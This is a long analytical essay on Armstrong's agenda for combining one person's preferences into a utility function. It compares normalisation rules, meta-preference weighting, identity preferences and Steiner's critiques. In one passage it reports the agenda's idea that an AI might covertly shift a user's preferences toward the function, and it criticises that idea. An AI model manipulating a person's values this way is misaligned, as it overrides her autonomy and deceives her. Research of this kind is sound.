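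A commenter asked what it could mean to pay utility. Another answered that it means accepting something worse in one area of life to get something better in another. But Armstrong's formula measures each payment in the units of the function it comes from, so treating two payments as equal is another assumption. The payments become comparable only if both are measured in some other, common unit, such as minutes of Ruth's time.

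### The same preferences under each rule

Take four worlds, a, b, c and d, and two preferences of equal weight. The first gives the worlds utilities of (1, 0, 0, 0), and the second gives them (0, 1, 1, 0).

Both ranges are 1, so equal range leaves the values unchanged, and a, b and c tie. The first preference averages 1/4 and the second 1/2, so their best worlds are 3/4 and 1/2 above average. Mean-max therefore multiplies the first by 1.33 and the second by 2, and b and c win. The standard deviations are about 0.43 and 0.5, so equal variance multiplies the first by 2.31 and the second by 2, and a wins.

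The next two tests add worlds that should make no difference. The first adds two copies of a that differ from it only in details irrelevant to both preferences. The second adds a world e to the original four, with utilities of 0 and −1. Nobody would choose e, because it is no better than d for the first preference and worse for the second. For willingness to pay, the fallback is d and the payment is for each preference's own best world.

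| Rule | Original: a against b and c | With two copies of a | With e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1 against 1 | 1 against 1 | 1 against 0.5 |
| Mean-max | 1.33 against 2 | 2 against 1.5 | 1.25 against 1.25 |
| Equal variance | 2.31 against 2 | 2 against 2.12 | 2.5 against 1.34 |
| Willingness to pay, from d | 1 against 1 | 1 against 1 | 1 against 1 |

The copies reverse the result under both mean-max and equal variance. World e breaks the tie under equal range, because it doubles the range of the second preference and so halves that preference's influence on everything else. Neither change affects the result under willingness to pay, but adding a sixth world that scored very high on the second preference and very low on the first would. That result also depends on the fallback. If a were the fallback, no world would be better than it on the first preference, so that preference's unit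 would be zero.

This violates what economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that the ranking of two worlds not depend on which other worlds are on the list. Armstrong notes that every normalisation violates this requirement if it always chooses an outcome that no other outcome beats on every preference, and does not let one preference dictate the result.

Normalising only over the worlds currently on offer would make matters worse. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prove that every rule they study then produces cycles. Their example has three options, A, B and C. The first view, with a weight of 0.4, scores them 0, 1 and 2. The second, with a weight of 0.3, scores them 2, 0 and 1, and the third, also with a weight of 0.3, scores them 1, 2 and 0. When only two options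 are available, normalisation makes the gap between them the same size for every view, so the option favoured by more total weight wins. B then beats A 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C 0.6 to 0.4. A synthesiser therefore needs to set the units once, over all the worlds it may have to rank, so it matters which worlds are included.

### Equal range

Armstrong calls equal range the "dumbest" of the rules and was surprised by how well it did on formal tests. Under this rule, reversing a preference or adding copies of existing options doesn't change the preference's unit. The rule also isn't affected by information that no preference is about.

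Equal variance lacks this last property. Suppose Ruth will receive a job offer in blue or black ink, with equal probability, and will choose her holiday without seeing it. Once her possible plans include "accept if it's blue, refuse if it's black", many of them mix a good result with a bad one. This halves the variance of her job preference across plans, so equal variance multiplies that preference by an extra 1.41. Her holiday preference is unaffected, so the job gains influence just because of the ink. The range stays the same because she can still accept or refuse in both cases, and mean-max also has the property. Armstrong considers the failure of equal variance a big worry, because it means that nobody can safely leave irrelevant details out of a model.

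*Intertheoretic utility comparison: examples* compares five rules on a similar list of properties, and only equal range has all of them.

Another argument comes from economics. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weaken the conditions that Kenneth Arrow had shown no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy together, and apply them to preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles between outcomes. The main change is that independence of irrelevant alternatives no longer forbids the group's ranking from depending on how strongly people feel. The only method that meets all the weakened conditions is to rescale each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and add up the results. As they explain in their abstract, some dependence on other alternatives is unavoidable, because evidence that a person strongly prefers x to y has to come from comparing both with something else.

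Karni and Weymark list six derivations of the rule and add their own. They start from John Harsanyi's axioms for adding up utilities and add a condition that requires impartiality between any two people when their preferences conflict and are equally strong, and everyone else is indifferent.

These premises are much less plausible for the preferences of one person. Dhillon and Mertens's theorem requires utilities that express how someone would gamble. Ruth's wish for more smiling people has a utility function only because Armstrong's extension spaces its steps evenly, and nobody has asked her to gamble on smiles. Impartiality between people is reasonable because each has an equal claim to consideration, but there is no such reason to count Ruth's preference for one mug over another as much as her wish to stay alive. The weights can restore the difference, but then the comparison of strength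 comes entirely from the weights and not from the theorem.

Armstrong himself objects that equal range gives too much weight to the worst possible outcome, which may never be a serious option. Letting that outcome set the scale also seems to invite extortion. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that the rule ignores everything between the extremes. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Equal range makes lying as bad under the second theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under utilitarianism. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her confidence in the ban on lying is only 0.000001%.

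Something similar could happen to Ruth. Once the procedure has extended her fear of the alley into a ranking of all worlds by violence and theft, the range includes worlds of universal torture, and the danger in the alley covers only a tiny fraction of it. Her wish to keep a promise has only two levels, kept and broken, so every promise uses the whole range. At equal weights, she would walk through any number of dark alleys to keep a promise to be on time for coffee.

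### Mean-max and the random dictator

Armstrong long favoured mean-max normalisation, which scales every utility function so that an agent pursuing it alone gains the same amount by moving from a random outcome to the best one. This amount is also the most utility that an agent ignorant of its own goal would give up to learn it, since without that knowledge it could only act at random.

In *Toy model piece #2*, he applies the rule to two preferences of one person. In a population of a hundred, the person thinks the world is better the more people smile, but finds it creepy if 95 or more do. If n people smile, the two utilities are 2n − 100 and 2 × min(94 − n, 0). Their units under mean-max are 100 and about 0.42. The second unit is small because that function is at its maximum in most worlds, so its average is only slightly lower. At equal weights, the best world has 94 smiling people. This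 remains the best world unless the weight of the creepiness preference falls below 21/5050, or about 0.4%, of the other's.

Mean-max therefore greatly favours preferences that rule out a few bad worlds. Suppose there are 101 worlds, and one preference is for a single world over all the others, while a second is against a single world. Equal range gives both a span of 1, whereas mean-max gives the first a span of 1.01 and the second a span of 101. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject mean-max because it treats the two functions so differently even though they are mirror images of each other. Armstrong thinks the difference is acceptable and even desirable, because satisfying the second preference excludes only one world, while satisfying the first excludes a hundred.

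His defence has some appeal for one person's preferences, where a few firm aversions might well deserve to limit everything else. But it depends on how the investigator counts worlds. If the investigator splits the dreaded world into fifty versions, the span of the dread falls from 101 to 3, although Ruth dreads that world as much as before.

By September 2019, Armstrong had come to see the random policy as a problem. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, he points out that a random policy could mean typing letters at random or choosing at random among outcomes. If one option leads to twenty later choices and another to none, it is unclear whether to count two options or twenty-one. Such a policy also includes actions that none of the preferences favour.

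He proposed replacing it with the "random dictator", which picks one of the utility functions at random, according to their weights, and does whatever is best for that function. The new unit is the gap between a function's maximum value and its expected value under this lottery. In the four-world example, each preference is satisfied half the time, so both units are 0.5 and a, b and c tie. Adding the copies of a or world e doesn't change this.

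However, the rule counts weights twice. Suppose the first preference has a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1. The first then has an expected value of 0.9 under the lottery and a unit of 0.1, while the second has a unit of 0.9. Dividing the weights by the units gives 9 and 0.11, so the first preference counts 81 times as much as the second instead of 9 times. Armstrong saw the problem and was unsure how serious it was. The fixes he considered caused sudden jumps in the result.

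A commenter raised a problem about when to fix the units. Suppose someone fixes them while unsure how large the universe is, then learns that it is much larger than expected. A preference for as many happy lives as possible will now take nearly all of her effort. Armstrong considered using a separate unit for each possible size, but that would make this preference count for less in large universes, and he did not settle on an answer.

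### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the rules by a principle of "equal say", which holds that theories deserving equal confidence should have equal influence over decisions. They give two arguments that the principle favours equal variance.

The first is geometric. A utility function over four worlds is a point in four-dimensional space. A flat function, which gives every world the same value, has no influence on any choice, so a function's distance from the nearest flat function can measure its influence. In the four-world example, this distance is about 0.87 for (1, 0, 0, 0) and exactly 1 for (0, 1, 1, 0). The distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equalising the distances also equalises the variances.

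The proof assumes finitely many equally weighted options and Euclidean distance. If distance is instead the largest single difference, the same argument leads to equal range. If it is the sum of the absolute differences, the argument leads to a rule based on the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that Euclidean distance isn't obviously the right choice. The argument does exclude mean-max, which corresponds to no natural notion of distance.

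Their other argument uses the idea of voting power. It measures a theory's influence by how much better, by that theory's standards, decisions become on average when confidence in the theory increases by a tiny amount. This improvement is the same for every theory only if all have equal variance. If only the chance of changing a decision matters, and not how much is at stake, the theorem supports normalising by mean difference instead.

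This theorem assumes almost complete ignorance about what the other theories favour, so that relabelling the options would make no difference. It also assumes that each option's availability is independent of the others'. Neither assumption fits Ruth. Nearly all her preferences favour worlds in which she is alive and healthy, and her options aren't independent, since a cheap flat is usually on a darker street. A preference that agrees with most of her others will rarely change a decision, whatever its variance.

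It is also doubtful that one person's preferences should all have an equal say. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues report the objection that one can be unfair to people but not to theories, and this applies at least as well to preferences, such as a liking for mugs. In a footnote, they speculate that their method might help to balance different values, such as a government's concerns for welfare and for the environment, which is the closest they come to Armstrong's use of these rules.

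Both equal variance and mean-max need a list of worlds or a probability for each. Probabilities would solve the problem of copies, because a world and its duplicates could split the original's probability. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the probabilities a decision-maker would assign before seeing any evidence. Ruth has no such probabilities for the set of all possible worlds, so the designers would have to supply them, and would thereby partly decide how strong her preferences are.

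### The person's own trade-offs

Armstrong would accept a principled rule, but he prefers to base the unit on the trade-offs the person would make. Suppose Ruth would walk up to 25 extra minutes to avoid the alley and up to 5 to pass the bakery. The investigator can then express both preferences in minutes, whatever scales he began with, without considering a world of universal torture. Avoiding the alley counts five times as much as passing the bakery.

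A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed a similar rule that fixes the value of one dollar for every theory. He preferred it to equal range because it stops very remote possibilities from determining behaviour. Some theories hardly care about dollars, so he suggested using a broad basket of resources. Armstrong replied that the value of a dollar is a local property, and that the rule could give two nearly identical utility functions very different units. The commenter answered that most real decisions concern local changes.

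The commenter then found a flaw in his own rule. Suppose a theory values each extra dollar less than the last. If it receives fewer dollars, each becomes more valuable to it, which enlarges its unit and reduces its influence. It then receives even fewer dollars, and eventually none. He concluded that the rule still seemed sane for learning a person's values, but not for moral uncertainty. That is reasonable if the investigator measures Ruth's exchange rates over one short period and then leaves them fixed, because a theory loses all its dollars this way only if the rates are repeatedly recalculated.

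Local rates are least informative about the worlds that matter most. Ruth's 25 minutes set the scale of her fear at the alley, and the extension then applies that scale to riots and wars. If the extended function has the wrong shape, it could give large-scale violence far too much or too little weight, and she has never made a trade that would reveal the error. She may also refuse to trade some things at all. If she will not weigh a promise to her sister against minutes, this method gives no unit for that preference.

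### Preferences that nothing connects

When no comparison connects two groups of worlds, a common unit does not determine the position of one group relative to the other. *Toy model piece #5* sets that position arbitrarily, by the convention that every such group has the same average.

The robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs in *Full toy model for preference learning* shows what can go wrong. It dislikes any step to the right by an object on the conveyor belt, including the last step out of the room, with a weight of 1. It prefers a red cube on the floor to one on the belt with a weight of 2. For blue eggs, or bleggs, each of its weights is 3 lower. The weight of the floor preference would then be −1, which is not allowed, so Armstrong sets it to 0 and treats the preference as absent. Nothing then connects a blegg on the belt with a blegg anywhere else.

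The belt has four positions, so with the exit there are five states, each 1 worse than the one before. Setting their average to zero gives the four positions values of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the exit a value of −2. A blegg on the floor has a value of 0. By these values, the robot should spend its last moments moving bleggs from the floor to the left end of the belt. Armstrong calls the values very odd and says the common-sense values would run from 0 down to −4.

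The numbers also depend on the length of the belt. With ten positions and an exit, the first position would be worth 5. Giving the best world in each group the same value would be no better, because a blegg at the start of the belt would then be worth as much as one in its proper bin. We can do better by common sense because we know that the start of the belt is about as good as the floor, a fact that the procedure has discarded. Asking the robot one question would recover this fact, if the procedure could record "about equal" as an answer rather than as a missing preference.

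The same convention can distort a single preference. *Toy model piece #4* normalises each chain of worlds separately, which amounts to mean-max within the chain. If the preference is for one more person and each chain's utilities run from −1 to 1, adding a person raises utility by 2/3 in a village with room for three, but by about two trillionths on an Earth with room for a trillion. One extra villager then counts as much as some 300 billion extra people on Earth. Armstrong warned in the same post that extending this scheme to compare different chains would fail once several preferences had to be combined.

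### Whether the choice of rule matters

The agenda leaves many such decisions open, in the hope that they don't matter much and that every reasonable version will avoid disaster. For some preferences this is true. If ten preferences each have a different favourite, worth 1, and share a second choice, worth 0.5, every rule in the table of units gives them equal units (if the fallback for willingness to pay is an outcome they all rate at 0). The shared second choice then beats any favourite by 5 to 1. In the smiles example, equal range, mean-max and equal variance all choose 94 at equal weights. They differ only in how low the creepiness preference's weight must be, as a share of the other's, before everyone should smile: 6%, 0.4% and about 3% respectively.

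The three rules no longer agree if both preferences are reversed, so that smiles are bad but near-universal smiling is good. Armstrong found that mean-max then picks the world with no smiles, unless the second preference has about 1.93 times the weight of the first. Under equal range, no smiles and a hundred smiles tie, while equal variance picks a hundred. Changing the rule can therefore reverse the choice of world for the same person with the same weights. The rules agreed earlier because a compromise at 94 smiles satisfied both preferences almost completely, and no such compromise exists here.

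Changing the normalisation rule can also matter more than measuring the weights accurately. In the four-world example, switching from mean-max to equal variance raises the first preference relative to the second by a factor of 1.73, whereas the standard deviation of Ruth's answers about the alley was about a quarter of their average.

Suppose a preference for avoiding disaster gives 0 to worlds where everyone dies and 1 to all others. Equal range always gives it a span of 1. If 1% of the worlds on the list are deadly, mean-max gives it a span of 100 and equal variance a span of about 10. If 99% are deadly, equal variance still gives it about 10, but mean-max gives it only 1.01. A list of every physically possible world would probably look more like the second case, since few arrangements of matter contain living people. Mean-max would then give this preference little weight in the case where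 it matters most.

Equal range does guarantee that no combination of other preferences can outweigh one whose weight exceeds the sum of theirs, since every preference has a span of exactly 1. The drawback, as Sophie's ban on lying shows, is that a trivial preference with two levels also gets its full weight in every decision.

The commenter who proposed the dollar rule also suggested giving each set of values a share of resources now and leaving most of the negotiation until people understand aggregation better. Similarly, an AI working for Ruth could run several rules side by side. It could act where they agree, as they do about 94 smiles, and ask her before choosing between none and a hundred.

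## Meta-preferences: how they change the weights

Every weight so far has measured how strongly Ruth feels about something, but she does not approve of all her feelings. Her fear of flying is strong, and an AI that weighted it by strength alone would plan all her holidays around trains. She would like the fear to count for less.

Suppose there is a food bank near Ruth's flat. Four of her preferences about it belong to different kinds:

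- She wants it to stay open. This is an ordinary preference about the world.
- She wants to be one of the people who run it. This is an identity preference.
- She wishes her love of new clothes had less influence on her, so that she gave more. This is a meta-preference.
- She wants anyone who adds up her preferences to give less weight to those she is unsure of. This is a synthesis meta-preference, since it applies to any preference, whatever its content.

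A rich neighbour who paid for the food bank and hired its staff would satisfy her wish to keep it open and frustrate her wish to run it.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which Armstrong co-wrote, gives the example of people who have racist or sexist instincts and want to be rid of them. It also describes a third level. People often settle moral conflicts differently depending on how someone presents the issue, yet they want their ethics to be consistent, which can include wanting consistent meta-preferences.

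Many theories avoid these levels by relying on what a person would want with full information and plenty of time to think. Franklin and colleagues answer that this standard is itself a meta-preference. Some people believe that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, and an investigator who used only Ruth's calm judgements would have decided for her which of her preferences were the true ones.

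### The rule

Armstrong's agenda first combines the meta-preferences, in the same way as ordinary preferences, so that conflicting ones reach a compromise. The result then raises or lowers the weights of the preferences below. His earlier post *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes a calculation of this kind, which comes to

w′(v) = max(0, w(v) + Σ w′(m) e(m, v))

w(v) is the original weight of a preference v, and w′(v) is its new weight. e(m, v), which lies between −1 and 1, measures how strongly a meta-preference m endorses v. The sum is over the meta-preferences that the procedure has already processed.

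Suppose Ruth's fear of flying has a weight of 8, and her wish that it counted for less has a weight of 5. The wish lowers the fear's weight to 3. If she also believes, with a weight of 2, that people should trust their instincts, the two meta-preferences together lower the fear's weight by only 3, to 5. A visit to a friend abroad that is worth 4 to her would justify the flight if the fear's weight were 3, but not if it were 5.

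A meta-preference does not automatically override lower-level preferences. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behaviour need not override a strong love for a particular person. Franklin and colleagues also warn against letting a weak meta-preference override a strong preference.

The new weight cannot fall below zero, because rejecting a desire differs from wanting its opposite. Armstrong contrasts "I want to be thin", "I want to be fat" and "I don't want to care about my weight". The last can cancel the desire to be thin but should never produce a desire to be fat.

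Many meta-preferences are conditional. Two examples from *conditional meta preferences* are the wish to give up a cause if pursuing it leads to disaster, and the wish to keep a belief against strong evidence unless most of one's friends abandon it. The formula can handle these by setting e to zero until the condition holds. In the second example, however, Ruth's weights would change with her friends' opinions, whether or not they had good reasons.

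### Why the levels need an order

Suppose Ruth also thinks, with a weight of 4, that she is too quick to condemn her feelings. This lowers the weight of her wish to be less afraid of flying from 5 to 1, so the weight of her fear falls only from 8 to 7. If the procedure had started at the lowest level of meta-preferences, the wish would have lowered the fear to 3 before losing most of its weight. The agenda therefore starts at the highest level, so that each meta-preference has its final weight before it changes other weights.

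This requires every meta-preference to refer only to those below it. Ruth's may not, since her wish to be spontaneous might count against her wish to be disciplined, and vice versa. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* handles such cycles by running the calculation in every possible order and averaging the results. Suppose spontaneity has a weight of 5 and discipline 3, and each counts fully against the other. Taking spontaneity first gives 5 and 0, while taking discipline first gives 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 and 1.5, so both wishes keep some weight.

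Armstrong said there was no real insight in this method and that he wanted something that always gave an answer. The method is also slow, because twenty values can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, although an AI could average over a random sample of those orders.

A commenter on the post proposed explicit levels instead, with each level judging only the one below. A wish can then appear on many levels, and its true weight is the value the calculation approaches as the number of levels grows. With weights of 5 and 3, spontaneity settles at 5 and discipline at 0. If both weights are 5, however, the calculation never settles, because both wishes get their full weight when the number of levels is odd and zero when it is even. The commenter thought this might be a good way to detect contradictions. The 2019 agenda instead assumes an order and leaves cycles as an open problem.

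### The robot's meta-preferences

*Full toy model for preference learning* gives the sorting robot two meta-preferences. The first, with weight 1, is that its preferences about red cubes (rubes) and blue eggs (bleggs) should be symmetric. The second, with weight 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter.

The robot's original weights were 20, 12 and 12 for rubes and 17, 9 and 9 for bleggs. Full symmetry would put both sets at 18.5, 10.5 and 10.5, which would require a meta-preference with a weight of 1.5. A meta-preference with a weight of 1 can move each weight by only 1, which gives 19, 11 and 11 for rubes and 18, 10 and 10 for bleggs.

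Refitting the utilities by least squares changes the robot's utility for sorting from 10.46 V_r + 8.60 V_b to 9.84 V_r + 9.22 V_b. Sorting five rubes used to be worth slightly more than sorting six bleggs, but now sorting fifteen rubes is worth about as much as sorting sixteen bleggs.

The meta-preference that only bins should matter has a larger effect. Only two preferences don't involve bins: the dislike of steps along the conveyor belt (weight 1) and the preference for rubes on the floor over rubes on the belt (weight 2). Together they produce values from +2, for a blegg at the start of the belt, to −4.44, for a rube that leaves the room. The meta-preference removes all of these values, even though its weight is only 2.

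It can do so because it acts on the weights before the procedure turns them into utilities, so it only has to cancel weights of 1 and 2. The values are larger than the weights because a rube loses utility when it goes onto the belt and again at every step along it.

This makes a preference recorded as many small steps easy to delete. Suppose Ruth dislikes each extra minute in a queue with a weight of 0.1, so her dislike of an hour's wait adds up to 6. A faint wish to be more patient, also with a weight of 0.1, would cancel her dislike of every minute, and so of the whole hour. If the investigator had instead recorded a single preference against hour-long queues, with a weight of 6, the same wish would have lowered it only to 5.9. The influence of a meta-preference therefore depends on how the investigator divides up the preference it applies to.

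Deleting the belt values removes the robot's odd reason to move bleggs from the floor to the belt. Symmetry alone might have done this too. The preference for the floor over the belt has a weight of 2 for rubes and 0 for bleggs. Changing both weights to 1 would make them equal and give bleggs the missing connection between belt and floor.

Deleting the values also removes a reason for caution. With the belt values, letting through a strange object that might count as a rube could lower utility by 4.44, so the robot might press the button that stops such objects. Without them, it has no reason to press the button. The robot wanted only the bins to matter, and nothing in the example suggests it had considered this consequence.

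### Preferences about the procedure

Armstrong also gives the robot a synthesis meta-preference about the standard deviations of its weights, which the procedure has not used so far. The robot wants each weight reduced by its standard deviation before its preferences are combined.

The comparison between the bins has a standard deviation of 1, and each comparison with the floor has a standard deviation of 2. These reduce the weights to 18, 9 and 9 for rubes and 17, 8 and 8 for bleggs. Refitting with these weights gives Armstrong's result of 9 V_r + 8.40 V_b.

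This rule treats an uncertain preference as a weaker one. If Ruth's answers about the alley average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.4, the best estimate of her aversion is still 6, but the rule gives 4.6. This is another problem with using one number for both strength and confidence.

The robot does not get the new method outright. Armstrong mixes the result with that of the default procedure, using the weight w of the synthesis meta-preference and a weight d for the default:

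U = (d × default result + w × revised result) / (d + w)

If w and d are equal, the robot's utility is about 9.42 V_r + 8.81 V_b. If d is three times w, it is about 9.63 V_r + 9.01 V_b. The choice of d makes little difference here but could make a large one for somebody with firm views on method. If d were zero, a passing opinion about aggregation would determine the whole procedure, while an enormous d would prevent even a lifelong conviction from having any effect. Ruth's ordinary meta-preferences need only weights relative to her other preferences, but none of her preferences determines d, so the designers have to choose it.

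Armstrong suspected that few people have strong intuitions about how to resolve contradictions between methods. He expected that most of those who do are trying to benefit a particular value they hold. If he is right, a fairly high d would limit how much someone could gain by supporting a convenient method.

Synthesis meta-preferences can change how the procedure works but can't specify its result. They can give simple preferences extra weight, but they can't require the synthesised utility function to be simple, because that is a judgement on the outcome as a whole. Armstrong has met people who seem to strongly prefer pure total utilitarianism to a mixture of 99.99% total utilitarianism and 0.01% something else. A small increase in the weight of simple preferences would not satisfy them.

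### Preferences that reject the procedure

A philosopher might reject the default procedure, perhaps because she thinks it wrong to add values up. Armstrong would still use that procedure to combine this view with her other views on method. Some method has to come first, though it may seem unfair to judge a method by its own rules. If there are several levels of meta-preferences, the highest determines how to combine the next one down.

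One reason for a fixed starting point is that views on method can contradict each other. A person may want a simple moral system but also believe that human values are fragile and that simplifying them would destroy something important. If the two views are equally strong, the person can't use either one to settle the conflict.

Meta-preferences about the synthesis method can also apply to themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so a bonus for simple preferences would increase its weight. Suppose its weight is 4 and every simple preference gets a bonus equal to half its current weight. After one round its weight is 6, which raises the bonus to 3 and the weight to 7, and so on towards 8. If the bonus equalled the full weight, the total would grow without limit. Starting with a fixed procedure prevents this by setting the preference's weight before it affects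 anything else. Armstrong would let meta-preferences determine more of their own synthesis if somebody found a method that always reached an answer and did not let preferences strengthen themselves in this way.

The agenda leaves out "penalise all simple meta-preferences" because it is itself a simple meta-preference. Suppose it starts with a weight of 4 and subtracts its current weight from the starting weight of every simple meta-preference, including itself. Its weight then falls to zero, so it imposes no penalty and its weight returns to 4. A weight of 2 would be stable, since 4 minus 2 is 2, but the repeated calculation never reaches it. The earlier post avoided the simplest cases by not applying any value to itself. Armstrong thinks methods for reasoning under logical uncertainty could probably handle formal paradoxes like this.

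He worries more about people's dislike of being told what they want. If an AI shows Ruth a utility function and says it represents her real preferences, she may well answer "no", whatever the function contains. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* calls this "You're not the boss of me!" and suggests that if she would object equally to every result, the AI might as well ignore the objection. If she would object more to some results than to others, the AI can count the difference as one preference among many.

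The agenda also suggests involving her in building the function, so that she is more willing to accept it. It suggests that an AI might subtly shift her preferences towards the function if the designers were confident it was safe. A reader asked why the AI should not let her change the function. She might learn from experience that being capricious doesn't serve her well, but if she discovered the manipulation, she would have even more reason to rebel.

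Franklin and colleagues argue that people also have preferences about how their preferences form, and that a change in preferences can be wrong even if the person approves of the outcome. Someone who rejects a utility function because an AI imposed it on her has such a preference, and covert persuasion would violate it even if she never found out.

### Identity preferences and the smoothed minimum

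Armstrong noticed that he trades off his preferences in two ways. He values reducing both poverty and the risk of human extinction, and would be content to put all his effort into whichever he could do more about. He also values being generous and reading interesting books, but would complain if he never read again, however generous he became. He therefore adds up the preferences about the world, and proposes combining the preferences about what sort of person to be by taking something close to their minimum.

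For two equally weighted identity preferences with utilities U₁ and U₂, one version is

S = (U₁e^(−λU₁) + U₂e^(−λU₂)) / (e^(−λU₁) + e^(−λU₂))

The lower of the two utilities gets most of the weight, and a larger λ brings S closer to the exact minimum. Suppose Ruth's utilities for generosity and reading are 9 and 1 in one life, and 4 and 4 in another. The first life has the higher sum, 10 to 8, but with λ equal to 1 its smoothed minimum is only about 1, compared with 4 for the second.

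Comparing lives by their minimum utility takes more information than comparing them by their sum. Adding 5 to every utility for reading leaves the preference the same and changes no comparison between sums. But the lower of the two utilities would then be 6 in the first life and 4 in the second, so the minimum would favour the first life. Normalisation rules that set only a common unit are therefore not enough. Someone also has to decide what amount of reading is as good as a given amount of generosity.

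The formula can also penalise improvement. If reading stays at 0 while generosity rises from 0, S reaches about 0.28 when generosity is 1.28, then falls back towards 0. Above 1.28, an AI could have a slight reason to make Ruth less generous. Another smooth version, −(1/λ) log(e^(−λU₁) + e^(−λU₂)), avoids this because it always rises when either utility does.

*Full toy model for preference learning* illustrates the idea with a second sorting robot in the same room. Let U be the utility from the first robot's sorting and U* the utility from the other robot's. When asked in advance, the first robot doesn't care which of them sorts an object, so its utility is U + U*. Halfway through the task, it strongly wants to have contributed at least as much as the other robot, so it prioritizes its own sorting until it has caught up. After that, it doesn't mind who does the rest.

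Without smoothing, this gives a utility equal to the lower of 2U and U + U*. Suppose the first robot has produced 20 and the other 50, so the utility is 40. If the first robot sorts an object worth 10, the utility rises by 20, but if the other robot sorts it, the utility doesn't change. Once the first robot has reached 60 against 50, the same object adds 10 whichever robot sorts it. A footnote in the post gives smoothed weights that don't match this, because under them a robot far ahead would value only the other robot's sorting.

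The robot's answer in advance conflicts with its answers during the task, so the procedure needs a default for choosing between them. A meta-preference can replace that default. Suppose the robot wants its future judgements to count and believes they will agree with its present indifference. The procedure can predict that they won't, so it uses the smoothed minimum, which follows the robot's meta-preference and corrects its false belief. Deferring to later judgements is safer for the robot than it would be for Ruth, because the robot's depend only on how much each robot has sorted, whereas an AI could influence Ruth's in many ways.

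Some identity preferences concern how a person achieves something. *Gratification* gives examples in which how somebody wins a game, solves a problem or eats a familiar food matters, rather than the outcome. If Ruth enjoys solving crosswords, an AI that filled in the answers would give her the finished puzzle but take away the solving she enjoys. The post treats such cases as either preferences or sources of enjoyment, and the agenda classes them with identity preferences.

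Armstrong does not think the smoothed minimum is essential. He would rather copy the person's own exchange rates, and *Relative exchange rate between preferences* allows these to vary with how far each preference is already satisfied. Ruth might give up a lot for an evening's reading after a month without opening a book, but much less after a week in a library. Rates like these would protect her reading without a special formula for identity. Armstrong keeps the distinction anyway because he thinks it is crucial to get identity right and would rather distinguish too much than too little.

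### Steiner's objections

In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Charlie Steiner questions whether meta-preferences are definite enough for such rules. He considers a smoker who wants to quit. This might mean that the smoker would take a pill that stopped him smoking, that he has certain emotions and talks in certain ways, or that he would edit an AI's code so that it did not count smoking among his real preferences. Steiner thinks these have no common essence and are only parts of a pattern that people use to describe and predict each other.

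These readings can give different results under Armstrong's rule. Suppose the smoker's craving has a weight of 8. If his willingness to take the pill suggests a meta-preference with a weight of 10, the craving disappears from the sum. If his way of talking suggests a weight of 3, the craving keeps a weight of 5, and an AI might go on buying his cigarettes. Armstrong would look for the smoker's internal judgement and treat the pill, the talk and the code as evidence of it. This is consistent, but if Steiner is right, the smoker may have no single judgement with a single weight.

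As Ruth acts on her meta-preferences, each change in her values may change her view of what to change next. Steiner compares this process to water flowing downhill. The water may stop at a nearby lake, where Ruth is still recognisably herself and perhaps a little more consistent. Or it may run down to the ocean, where many different people would end up with the same values and no trace of where each began.

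Armstrong's rule avoids this process because it uses the meta-preferences Ruth has now, works down through the levels once and stops. The result can ignore something she cares about, but it can't drift for long. However, the rule doesn't account for how a real change in one value can spread to others. The host of Steiner's talk remarked that trying to become more agreeable can have surprising effects on a person's other values. The rule would raise the weight of Ruth's agreeable preferences and leave her other preferences unchanged, unless another meta-preference referred to them.

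When someone asked about treating a person as several agents, Steiner said one could imagine a parliament in which meta-preferences gradually change each member's share of the vote. This is close to Armstrong's rule. Steiner doubted he would adopt the idea, because people change suddenly as well as gradually. This matters for the rule mainly when Ruth would judge her changed self very differently from how she judges herself now.

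Steiner has also distinguished two ways of dealing with the endless levels above a person's preferences. One treats each level as the source of the level below and looks for values that would approve of themselves. The other, which he prefers, treats the higher levels as small corrections that quickly become negligible. Armstrong's rule for ordinary meta-preferences mostly fits the second approach, because each meta-preference can shift a weight by no more than its own weight. But nothing in the rule makes the corrections shrink from one level to the next. If Ruth held a preference with a weight of 5 at every level, and each fully rejected the one below, her original preference would survive or vanish depending on whether the number of levels was odd or even. Steiner's approach therefore works well with the rule only for people whose higher preferences are weaker than their lower ones.

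Steiner's own proposed fix is to ask an AI what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. The AI would shift its model of human values in the direction that "self-improvement" usually implies, without simulating anyone's growth. A person can similarly say what somebody better would do without imagining years of reflection. This doesn't require a list of weights, but it relies on general ideas of what improvement means, and Ruth may not share them. He admits it could also go wrong if the AI's concepts were unlike human ones.

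His most direct criticism of the agenda is in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. He argues that people often say things about how to reason about values that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them, so he trusts the AI less with each added step of such reasoning. He agrees that Armstrong's scheme needs this reasoning, but he blames the design, which collects many separate answers and relies on people's stated principles to make them consistent, instead of having the AI build one explicit model of the person.

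The rule limits the damage because a bad principle has to outweigh the preferences it opposes, and the default weight d reduces the influence of bad ideas about method. But these limits help only if people hold their bad principles weakly. A principle with a weight of 2 was enough to make the robot give up its caution, so a person who is certain that feelings are irrational could lose far more.

Another critic raised a similar worry with Armstrong, that many people seem to have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to the preferences than to the meta-preferences. The designers would then have to judge which people's meta-preferences were terrible. Armstrong also said he was working on how to avoid meta-preferences that are both ignorant and confident. The two-robot example shows how to correct a meta-preference that rests on a false prediction,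 but it does not help with a person who knows all the facts and still has a bad principle.

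## Adequacy: when the result is good enough

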